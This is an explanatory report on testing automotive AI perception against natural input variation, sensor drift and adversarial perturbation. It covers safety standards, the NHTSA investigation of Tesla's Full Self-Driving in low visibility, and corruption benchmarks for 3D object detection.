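# Input variance, sensor drift and adversarial perturbation in the testing of automotive AI

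## Three sources of unexpected input and what a test of each measures

Cars increasingly rely on machine-learning models to interpret sensor data. A camera, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses) produces a stream of numbers, which the model turns into something a driving function can use, such as a box around a pedestrian, the course of a lane or a steering angle. Automatic emergency brakes, lane-keeping assistants and driverless taxis depend on this step. Cars also use models for less visible tasks, such as estimating a battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature.

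Developers fit a model to recorded examples and know much less about how it will behave on inputs unlike those examples. Such inputs arise because the world varies, the sensor changes, or someone deliberately alters the input. Engineers use "robustness" for resistance to all three, so it is easy to mistake a pass on one kind of test for a pass on the others. The tests measure different quantities, and following a single reading through the car shows why.

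### From the scene to the model

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) describes such a path. The test car, a Volkswagen Passat, carries five cameras and three lidars. The camera-based driving model starts with frames of 800 by 503 pixels. Pre-processing software removes the top 204 rows and the bottom 35, leaving mostly road surface, and a neural network computes a steering command from the cropped image. The command moves the car, which changes the next frame. For the lidar data, software removes the ground points, groups the remaining points into clusters, draws a three-dimensional box around each cluster and passes the boxes to the route-planning software.

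Input variance enters at the start of this path, with the street, the weather and the light. It also includes the ordinary noise that a properly working sensor adds to every reading. Sensor drift enters one step later and makes the same street in the same light produce different numbers than before. Parts other than the sensor can also matter. ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), mentions the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera and vibration where a sensor is mounted on the car.

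An attacker can change the scene by putting a sticker on a traffic sign, act on the sensor by aiming a laser at a lidar, or break into the car's network and change the data on their way to the model. Lambertenghi and colleagues inject their test perturbations at this last point. Their software alters the raw sensor stream and sends it on, without any modification to the driving software.

A compact notation keeps these entry points apart:

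x = s(w, θ) + δ

Here x is the input that reaches the model, w is the scene, and s is the sensor with its pre-processing, which turns a scene into numbers. The symbol θ stands for the sensor's state: its optics, its electronics, its position and its angle. A freshly calibrated sensor has the state θ₀. The last term, δ, is a change that an attacker adds, and it is zero when there is no attack. An attacker may also leave δ at zero and alter w. (For lidar one should not take the plus sign too literally, since an attacker there adds or deletes points.)

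The cause of an unexpected input determines which term applies. *Input variance* is ordinary variation in w, together with normal sensor noise, while θ stays at θ₀ and nobody interferes. *Sensor drift* is a gradual movement of θ away from θ₀. If θ jumps, because a signal sticks at one value or leaves its valid range, engineers call this a *sensor fault*. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change, whether in the scene, at the sensor or in the data, that someone chose in order to make the model err.

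This report defines the three sources by cause because different causes can produce data that look the same. A branch in front of a stop sign and a strip of tape across it can hide the same pixels, and a grainy image can come from a dark night, an ageing chip or an attacker. Published papers differ in what they call adversarial. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "adversarial driving scenarios" for vandalised signs, accidental obstructions and bad weather. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reserves "adversarial" for malicious manipulation and classes snow, motion blur and over-exposure as natural distribution shift, meaning conditions that were rare in training. The second usage is closer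 to a division by cause, though an input counts as adversarial here only if someone meant to target a model. A teenager who sprays a sign for fun has no such aim, so the result is input variance, even if it looks like an attack.

The cause of an unexpected input matters to a tester because it determines how often the input occurs and how long it lasts. Fog lifts after a few hours, and how often it occurs doesn't depend on any model's weaknesses. A tilted camera affects every scene until someone repairs it. An attacker chooses a place and a pattern because the model fails there, and can use them again.

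### What each test estimates

Before any test can produce a number, someone has to say what counts as a failure, and this is less obvious than it sounds. Vassilev and colleagues tie the answer to stopping distance. Their car must recognise a stop sign while it still has room to brake comfortably, and they compute that room as

s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

with speed s in kilometres per hour, reaction time r in seconds and road friction f. At about 48 km/h and a reaction time of one second, this gives 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A detector that first recognises the sign at 40 metres therefore passes on a dry road and fails on a wet one. Rain can count against the system twice, since it degrades the image and also moves the line between pass and fail.

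With failure settled, a test of input variance estimates a rate:

R(θ₀) = the probability of failure at x = s(w, θ₀), when w comes from a stated distribution of scenes.

The tester draws scenes from a distribution of driving conditions, counts the failures and calculates a failure rate with a margin of error. That rate applies only to the distribution sampled, so the same car can have different failure rates on Californian afternoons and Norwegian winter mornings.

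A test of sensor drift estimates the curve R(θ). The tester keeps the scenes the same and moves the sensor, for instance by turning the camera half a degree, then one degree, then two, and records R(θ) at each step. The tester can then use the curve to find how far θ can go before R(θ) crosses an acceptable limit. Predicting when a car will reach that point also requires measuring how fast real sensors drift in service.

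An adversarial test asks for the worst result within a budget. The budget, B, states what the attacker may change: each pixel by at most a given amount, a sticker of at most a given size, a laser of at most a given power. For each scene the question is whether any change inside B makes the model fail, and one such change is enough:

A(B) = the share of scenes in which at least one change within B causes a failure.

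The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), on statistical methods for testing neural networks, proposes essentially this measure, the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. To find harmful changes, it suggests, among other methods, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which use the model's gradients to work out which small change would do the most harm. No such search covers every possible change, so the share of scenes in which it succeeds is a lower bound on A(B) that a better search may raise. A hundred failed attacks also provide no confidence level, because they are not a random sample of the attacks that exist. Other methods in the draft estimate the size of the smallest harmful change, and ISO recommends these for comparing models, not for judging a model in absolute terms. In June 2026, ISO still listed the document as a draft, with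 voting closed.

Sampling and searching are easy to confuse in practice because testers often imitate weather by editing recorded data. Engineers call this kind of synthetic, graded degradation a *corruption*. It changes x after the sensor has produced it, at the same point where δ is added. In one of the lidar weather models of Lambertenghi and colleagues, a point at distance d survives with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the severity. With an α of 0.01 per metre, about 61% of the points at 50 metres survive, and about 37% of those at 100 metres. The model removes points at random, whereas an attacker allowed to delete the same number would delete the ones on a pedestrian.

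Their full catalogue holds 72 perturbations, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar, which they sort mostly by appearance and type of effect, such as noise, blur, weather and distortion. Synthetic fog imitates a change in w, while missing laser beams and a misaligned point cloud imitate a change in θ. None of the 72 comes from a search for the tested model's weak points, so even a perfect score on all of them would not determine A(B).

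Two complications apply to all of these quantities. The first is that results can differ depending on whether a tester measures failure in the model or in the moving car. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied their perturbations to recorded data, then to data replayed on the car's own computers, and finally to live sensor streams while the car drove itself. Some camera perturbations that looked mild on the recordings led to lane departures or collisions on the road, while others that strongly affected the model's measured accuracy had little visible effect on the driving. Feedback is a likely reason, since a steering error shifts the next camera frame in a moving car but not on a recording. The evidence comes from one car on one 450-metre street with a 30 km/h limit, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other vehicles. Even so, it shows that a model-level failure rate is a poor substitute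 for a rate of dangerous driving.

The second complication is that the sources can coincide. Vassilev and colleagues ran five object detectors, mostly on simulated scenes, and found that fog and low sun reduced performance more than any other single condition. Performance also dropped when bad weather coincided with an altered or partly hidden sign. The draft standard accordingly requires a tester to examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then meaningful combinations.

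### Three thousand scenes in fog

Suppose a developer runs a pedestrian detector on 3,000 independent fog scenes with a freshly calibrated camera, and the detector misses no pedestrians. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls below 5% when p exceeds about 0.001. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The general shortcut, called the rule of three, puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

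The limit depends on the scenes being independent. If the 3,000 scenes are 30 near-identical frames from each of 100 drives, the effective number of trials is closer to 100, and the limit rises to about 3%.

Even if the scenes are independent, the result does not extend to the same car next year without further evidence. All 3,000 trials used the same sensor state, θ₀, so the test sampled only one sensor state. The clean run is statistically compatible with any failure rate for a camera that has since tilted by two degrees, and three million more scenes with the calibrated camera would not change this. An engineer may have good physical reasons to expect only a slight decline, but those reasons need their own support, ideally a measured curve R(θ).

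The result also doesn't limit an attacker. If one fog scene in 10,000 contains some arrangement of shapes that makes the detector fail, a random sample of 3,000 scenes will miss all such cases about 74% of the time, and the developer will then report no failures. Someone who discovers the arrangement can paint it on a wall and cause the failure whenever there is fog, so a failure that occurs in 0.01% of randomly sampled scenes may occur in close to 100% of the attacker's attempts. Random sampling is even less useful for finding many other adversarial perturbations, which would never appear in a sample of natural scenes, however large.

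*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) states that test data reflect assumptions about where and how people will use a system, and that the data a system receives in operation can differ considerably from the data its developers had. In the fog example, two of these assumptions are θ = θ₀ and δ = 0. They are easy to overlook because no column in the data set records them.

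Longer tests do not remove the problem either. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a safety target. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million kilometres without an event to support that figure at 95% confidence. A test fleet's sensors do age over that distance, so the result is an average over whatever states they happened to be in. If the test cars were mostly new and well maintained, the average overstates the safety of a ten-year-old car in private hands.

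For a network that no longer changes after release, ISO's draft requires collecting representative data from actual use at regular intervals and checking the network against the thresholds it had to meet before release. Riskier applications should be checked more often. These checks can catch sensor drift if the data come from sensors that have aged along with the fleet. They are much less effective against attacks that have not yet occurred.

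### Inside and outside the operational design domain

A failure rate is meaningful only for a defined set of scenes. The maker of a driving function defines this set by specifying an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the function should work. Tests inside this domain measure something different from tests outside it.

ISO's draft calls these in-domain and out-of-distribution robustness, and explains them with a speech recogniser intended for German as spoken in Germany. Background chatter or a cheap microphone is an unusual condition inside the intended domain. Austrian German is outside it. Users can learn what to expect from a test with Austrian speakers, but the test doesn't extend the intended domain to Austrian German. For a motorway assistant intended for dry and rainy weather, heavy spray behind a lorry would be an unusual condition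 inside the domain, and snow would be outside it.

The draft adds a subtler case, in which every input is familiar but the mix has changed. If a driving function fails in 0.1% of fog scenes and 0.01% of clear ones, its overall failure rate is about 0.012% in a region with fog 2% of the time and 0.028% in a river valley with fog 20% of the time. The rate more than doubles, although every scene is within the domain and the car is unchanged.

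When a function is outside the domain it was designed for, a test should often measure whether it detects this rather than how well it drives. A function not designed for snow, for example, has to detect that it has left its domain and then warn the driver, slow down or refuse to start. A test of this ability counts both misses and false alarms. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analyse an example with hands-off driving, which their function permits only on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, the software places it on the motorway, and the driver accepts the car's offer of hands-off driving. No component has broken, and a test confined to motorways would never reveal the problem.

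An operational design domain mostly describes w. A car with a misaligned camera on a sunny motorway is well inside the domain, and so is a car approaching a doctored sign. The draft classes adversarial robustness as in-domain for a similar reason, because the attacked input is very close to a normal one. A maker can therefore deal with fog by excluding it from the domain, but can't exclude drift or attackers in a comparable way.

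### Four standards and the safety case

The car industry's main standards also divide the field by cause. ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers systems that have no fault but still perform inadequately, for example because an algorithm handles variations in sensor input or weather poorly. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. The standard's scope statement (ISO, 2022) excludes both the faults that ISO 26262 covers and cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE International, 2021) covers attacks and sets out a *threat analysis and risk assessment*, which rates them by their impact and by how easily someone could carry them out. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI elements of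 a vehicle. Its overview of related publications lists those two standards but not ISO/SAE 21434.

Gradual drift is hard to classify in this scheme because a sensor can move a long way from θ₀ before anyone would call it broken. Abbaspour and colleagues treat calibration drift as an insufficiency rather than a malfunction, which places it under ISO 21448. Another team could reasonably call it a malfunction, and there is a risk that each group of engineers assumes the other has dealt with it.

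The *safety case* is the place to catch such gaps. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it is central to UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) stresses that the claim concerns a particular application in a specified environment. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, and that a safety case has to connect them.

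Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine sample requirements for a module that checks whether a car is inside its domain, and these address input variance and drift but not attacks. For input variance, accuracy must fall by less than 1% under moderate camera noise, light to moderate rain or fog, and satellite-positioning errors of up to five metres. For drift, the module must test the camera's calibration every ten minutes while the car is in use, and if the error exceeds two pixels, it must recalibrate or switch to other sensors before full automation resumes. No requirement covers a forged satellite signal, although one could move the car's apparent position just as an honest error does. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list only as a proof of concept. A safety case that stopped there would have evidence for R(θ₀) and a safeguard against large movements of θ, but no evidence on A(B).

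## Fog, glare and dust: the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

Since October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has investigated Tesla crashes in fog, sun glare and airborne dust. The cars were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), an optional system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. FSD perceives the road only through cameras. NHTSA does not describe any broken cameras or attackers in these crashes, so they are a case of input variance.

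The investigation began with how FSD drives in such conditions. It now centres on a second function, the *degradation monitor*, which should detect when the camera images become too poor to rely on and warn the driver.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the summary that opened the case on 17 October 2024, lists four crashes and an estimated 2,410,002 cars with FSD. In one crash, the Tesla killed a pedestrian, a 71-year-old woman from Mesa, Arizona, according to KQED. At this stage, NHTSA described the suspected problem broadly as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

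On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. The count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA learned of seven from media reports or the crash reports it requires of manufacturers, and of two from Tesla. The investigation now covered 3,203,754 cars equipped with FSD, an increase partly due to NHTSA adding newer model years. NHTSA had also narrowed the suspected problem. Its opening summary for the new phase, again titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), defines the problem as a failure of the monitor to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

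The Tesla news site Teslarati (2026) pointed out that an engineering analysis often comes before a recall but does not guarantee one. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, with answers due on 12 August, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) later extended the deadline for some of them. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a further Tesla crash on 13 October, still gives the March upgrade as the latest stage of the visibility investigation. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports neither a recall nor the closure of the investigation.

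### Findings, allegations and Tesla's position

Tesla introduced the monitor when it began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. In its closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA reported that in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

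These findings concern particular crashes. The broader claim that the monitor is defective across the fleet remains an allegation. NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns", and in its July 2026 letter it still refers to an "alleged defect". NHTSA is also concerned about the monitor as Tesla later updated it, but there is less public evidence about that version. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

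Tesla started work on that update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean it would have prevented them, because an earlier alert can affect a crash even if the driver still can't stop in time. NHTSA reports no comparable benefit for the other six crashes. Three in nine is not a success rate for the update, because the nine crashes are not a random sample of low-visibility driving. Even if they were, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%.

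The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Separately, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of late crash reports from Tesla, which attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

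Much of Tesla's technical defence is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, saying that competitors could use them to improve their own cars. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. Tesla does argue openly, according to a news report on the website of FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group, that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene. In a separate FSD investigation, regulators replied that many drivers said they had received no warning before the car behaved erratically.

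Tesla also points to its overall crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with Tesla's estimate of about 699,000 for the average US car. Teslas driven manually with active safety features went about 2.1 million miles between major collisions, which reduces FSD's advantage from roughly sevenfold to about two and a half times. Both comparisons combine all weather conditions. If 1% of miles were in poor visibility and the crash rate in those miles were ten times as high, the overall rate would rise by only 9%. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help in calculating the overall rate, but calculating a failure rate for fog also requires the number of miles driven in fog.

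### Testing the model and the monitor together

Suppose a driving model fails to detect the vehicle ahead in 1% of foggy scenes, and a separate test shows that the monitor misses 10% of foggy scenes. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.1% chance that the model fails without a warning in a foggy scene. This is correct only if the two failures are independent, and in a camera-only car they probably are not, because the model and the monitor use the same washed-out images. If the monitor misses 60% of the scenes in which the model fails, the rate is 0.6%. A tester can measure the actual rate only by recording both outputs on the same scenes.

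| | Monitor gives an alert | Monitor gives no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Model still performs adequately** | False alarm | Normal operation |
| **Model no longer performs adequately** | Useful warning, if it comes early enough | Missed degradation |

The rows depend on what the model can do, not on how bad the weather looks. Low sun that hides a lorry should trigger an alert even if the sky is clear, but light mist that the model handles well should not.

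False alarms matter because drivers learn to ignore them. Suppose visibility is degraded in 2% of driving minutes, and a monitor gives an alert in 95% of those minutes and in 5% of the others. About 72% of its alerts would be false. Raising the alert threshold would produce fewer alerts but more misses. In its letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the counts of correct alerts, false alarms and misses, the thresholds, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data sets. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the misses.

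Someone also has to decide when FSD should hand over to the driver. NHTSA asks Tesla to list the conditions in which the system keeps driving, those in which it disengages, and those it cannot recognise. This amounts to asking for the visibility limits of its operational design domain. Tesla's public statements suggest few such limits. The letter quotes a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". If those statements described the design, the monitor would have no visibility limit to enforce. NHTSA asks whether these and 13 other statements imply more capability than the system has.

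A test on still images would not measure how quickly the system responds to falling visibility. A slowly tilting camera may give a monitor many drives to detect the change, but a car can enter a fog bank within seconds. The test therefore needs image sequences with a known moment when visibility starts to fall. Synthetic fog can provide graded densities, and closed-track runs can check whether the results hold for real cameras. NHTSA asks for the time from the first appearance of the obscured area to its recognition, from recognition to the decision to continue or disengage, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement.

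The agency counts a crash as relevant if FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before it began. A crash therefore still counts if the system hands control to the driver three seconds before impact. A test should apply the same rule, because leaving out such crashes would make the system's record look better.

### Two seconds of warning

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in fog that limits visibility to 60 metres is 60 / 30 = 2 seconds away from a stationary vehicle when that vehicle comes into view. If the alert comes at that moment, the driver has that long to look up, understand the situation and act.

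The stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use for stop signs gives a braking distance of about 62 metres at this speed on dry asphalt, excluding reaction time. A driver who braked instantly would still hit the vehicle at about 20 km/h. With a reaction time of one second, the impact speed would be about 78 km/h, and with two seconds, the car would hit the vehicle before it began to slow. Steering around the vehicle might work if the next lane is free and the driver can see that it is.

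The takeover time, measured from the alert until the driver brakes or steers, determines how much earlier the warning has to come. With a takeover time of T seconds, the driver needs about 30·T + 62 metres to stop, which is 92 metres for one second, 152 for three and 212 for five. NHTSA has requested all of Tesla's research and testing on driver reaction times with FSD, including how the company recruited its test subjects, but no measured times from Tesla are public. In the 60-metre example, the car can't stop in time at any value of T, because braking alone takes about 62 metres. The monitor would have to alert the driver while visibility is still deteriorating, or the car would have to slow down on its own. A car can stop within 60 metres from about 83 km/h if the driver needs one second to take over, and from about 54 km/h if the driver needs three.

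The alert's design can lengthen T. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why and to see any studies of the effect on drivers. Tesla may have had a defensible reason, such as too many false alarms, but a silent yellow message does little to alert a driver who isn't looking at the screen.

Tesla's camera-based driver monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, according to the owner's manual cited by Digital Trends. People put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so the same glare could degrade the forward cameras and indirectly disable the check on whether the driver is watching the road. A test of the forward cameras and their monitor with an alert test driver would not reveal this combination.

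### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Critics of Tesla see additional sensors as a simpler remedy. Nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles combine cameras with radar and laser sensors to cope better with darkness and poor visibility (Fortune, 2024). The robotaxi company Waymo uses 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. A camera depends on ambient light and contrast, while radar and lidar send out their own signal. Low sun can saturate a camera but does not affect radar, and radar waves pass through fog much better than visible light. Lidar helps less in fog because the droplets scatter its laser light.

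In CCJ's *NHTSA investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature following crashes*, Kobi Marenko, who heads the radar company Arbe Robotics, warns that a camera-only approach carries significant safety risks in glare, fog and dust. He has an obvious commercial interest in this view, but that doesn't make him wrong about the physics. Radar could also help the monitor. If radar shows a vehicle ahead and the camera model shows an empty road, the disagreement is a sign of degradation that doesn't depend on the quality of the camera image.

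Musk's argument against radar concerns what happens when sensors disagree. The software has to choose which one to use, and a wrong choice means braking for nothing or driving into something real. If radar is the noisier of the two sensors, adding it can make the combined system worse. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote in messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's decision, answered that such radars were already available, and got no reply on that point.

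Musk has also argued that cameras should be enough for a car because people drive with their eyes alone. The comparison is somewhat persuasive in clear weather. But careful drivers slow down in fog to match how far they can see, so the comparison supports a camera-only car only if the car reliably does the same.

His signal-to-noise argument is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of the radar and on the weather. A sensor that adds mostly noise on a clear day may be the only useful one in a dust cloud. His concession about high-resolution radar also means that much of the dispute is about which hardware a carmaker can buy, and that has changed since 2021.

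The nine crashes cannot settle the dispute over radar, because they include no comparison with similar cars that had it. The title of an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", cannot settle it either. NHTSA mentions the document in its July letter and considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss, but its contents are not public. NHTSA also asks for Tesla's validation work in reduced visibility from before and after the change to cameras alone, and for any comparisons of performance across configurations. These records may be more informative, and would come close to the test needed to settle the dispute if Tesla ran both configurations through the same fog and glare with the monitor switched on.

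## Corruption benchmarks for 3D object detection

A fair comparison of two detectors in fog requires the same fog for both, but real fog varies. Researchers therefore often apply simulated corruptions to recordings made in good conditions, so that anyone can repeat the test without waiting for the right weather. A corruption benchmark combines clean recordings with a list of corruptions, several severity levels for each, and a score for the drop in performance.

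For cars, much of this work concerns 3D object detection, in which a model uses camera images, lidar points or both to place 3D boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The benchmarks work well for finding weaknesses and comparing detectors, but their headline score is weaker evidence of safety because it averages over conditions that have different causes and occur at very different rates.

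### The mean corruption error

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, an image classification benchmark that set the pattern for later corruption benchmarks. They applied 15 corruptions, such as snow, fog, blur and image noise, at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection. They asked researchers not to train models on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how models handle degradation they have not seen before.

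Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + A_2,c + … + A_5,c)

E_s,c is the tested model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A_s,c is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. ResNet-50, a newer network, had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

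A model can get a good mCE by being accurate on clean images. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 20% on clean images to 60% on corrupted ones, while the baseline model's rises from 40% to 80%. The model's CE is 60/80, or 75%, even though both error rates rose by 40 points. A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts the clean error first, which gives 40/40, or 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress on this score from AlexNet to the ResNet family.

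Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its approximate real-world frequency, but their mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruptions equally. Frost on the lens therefore counts as much as a change in daylight. This simplification is reasonable for comparing image classifiers, but less so for the car benchmarks that inherited it.

### Twenty-seven corruptions for cameras and lidar

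Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, adapted the method to 3D detection. They degraded three public collections of driving recordings, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, and called the results KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Their 27 corruptions, again with five severities each, fall into five groups:

- **Weather (4):** snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight.
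- **Sensor (10):** seven for lidar, including missing points, interference from other lidars and a narrowed field of view, and three kinds of camera noise.
- **Motion (3):** fast-moving objects, motion blur, and errors in correcting lidar points for the car's own movement.
- **Object (8):** objects with unusual shapes or orientations, or with missing or noisy lidar points.
- **Alignment (2):** camera and lidar data that do not match in space or in time.

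The score builds on average precision (AP). A detector attaches a confidence to every box it draws. A high confidence threshold removes false boxes but also loses real objects, and AP summarises this trade-off over all thresholds as a number from 0 to 100. Dong and colleagues average the AP over all corruptions and severities to get AP_cor, and calculate the relative loss as

RCE = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean

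"Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving" tests 24 detectors, 11 on KITTI-C, ten on nuScenes-C and three on Waymo-C. On nuScenes-C, the camera-only detectors lost more than 40% of their score on uncorrupted data, while detectors with lidar, alone or combined with cameras, lost less than 20%. The best was BEVFusion, which merges camera and lidar data into a single overhead map. Its mean average precision (mAP) over ten object classes fell from 68.45 to 61.03, a loss of 10.8%.

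Corruptions in the motion group lowered the scores of detectors with lidar the most. A lidar scans its surroundings while the car moves, so software has to correct the position of each point for the car's motion. Errors in this correction lowered BEVFusion's score to 27.57 and that of TransFusion, another camera-lidar detector, to 9.01.

Snow and rain each lowered every detector's score by more than 35% on KITTI-C, while most detectors with lidar lost little on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues suspect this is because the detectors had trained on nuScenes recordings that include rain. If they are right, the result depends as much on the training data as on the detector's design.

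The effect of a corruption also depends on the type of object. In KITTI-C's fog, the lidar detector PV-RCNN's score drops from 84.39 to 79.47 for cars, but from 54.49 to 0.67 for pedestrians. The three other lidar detectors with pedestrian results score between 0 and about 3 on pedestrians in fog. The benchmark's main results are for cars, so on their own they are misleading about how well lidar detectors handle this fog. The drop for pedestrians may be so large because a pedestrian reflects far fewer laser pulses than a car.

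### Sorting the corruptions by cause

The five groups are based on where a corruption appears, so one group can contain corruptions with different causes. The sensor group, for example, includes both laser pulses lost in a puddle (input variance) and a lidar with part of its view blocked. The table sorts all 27 corruptions by cause and averages BEVFusion's published nuScenes-C scores within each row.

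| Cause | Corruptions | BEVFusion, mean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | None | 68.45 |
| Input variance | 17: weather, objects, moving objects, motion blur, thinned-out points, missing patches, interference from other lidars | 63.90 |
| Input variance or a failing sensor | 6: three kinds of noise each for lidar and camera | 64.92 |
| Error in the car's estimate of its own motion | 1: faulty motion correction | 27.57 |
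| Sensor drift | 1: spatial misalignment | 68.39 |
| Sensor fault | 2: narrowed lidar view, stuck or delayed data | 38.10 |
| Adversarial perturbation | None | Not tested |
| **All 27 corruptions** | | **61.03** |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Dong and colleagues use the same camera noise to simulate both low light and a defective camera, so a poor score would not show whether the detector needs more night-time training or the car needs a new camera. The near-perfect score for misalignment is not reassuring, because on KITTI-C the same corruption halves the score of Focals Conv, another camera-lidar detector.

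The overall average of 61.03 is close to the scores for input variance because input variance accounts for 17 of the 27 entries, while sensor drift accounts for only one. A detector could therefore fail completely on a misaligned sensor and lose only about two and a half points overall. If BEVFusion had scored zero in fog at every severity, its average would have been 59.03, still ahead of TransFusion's 58.73 in second place.

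A detector with a higher average score can also be the wrong choice for a particular car. TransFusion averages 58.73 and FUTR3D, a third camera-lidar detector, averages 56.99, but with faulty motion correction TransFusion scores 9.01 and FUTR3D 31.87. A carmaker with an unreliable positioning system would probably do better with FUTR3D.

A single low score also needs interpretation. Narrowing the lidar's view reduces BEVFusion's score to 27.17. The five severities leave only 210 to 90 degrees of the full circle, about 42% on average, and the benchmark still counts objects in the removed part as misses. CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, keeps 35% of its clean score, roughly what one would expect. BEVFusion's result is more worrying because it keeps just 40% even though its six cameras still cover the full circle, so it apparently makes little use of them where the lidar has no data.

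### Why the average is not a risk figure

Suppose a detector misses 2% of objects in clear weather, 10% in rain and 30% in fog. These numbers are invented. Their plain average is 14%. If 90% of driving takes place in clear weather, 9% in rain and 1% in fog, and objects are equally common in all three, the share of objects missed is

0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 30% = 3%.

The plain average overestimates how often the detector misses something by a factor of almost five. It would underestimate this for a detector that performs worst in the most common conditions.

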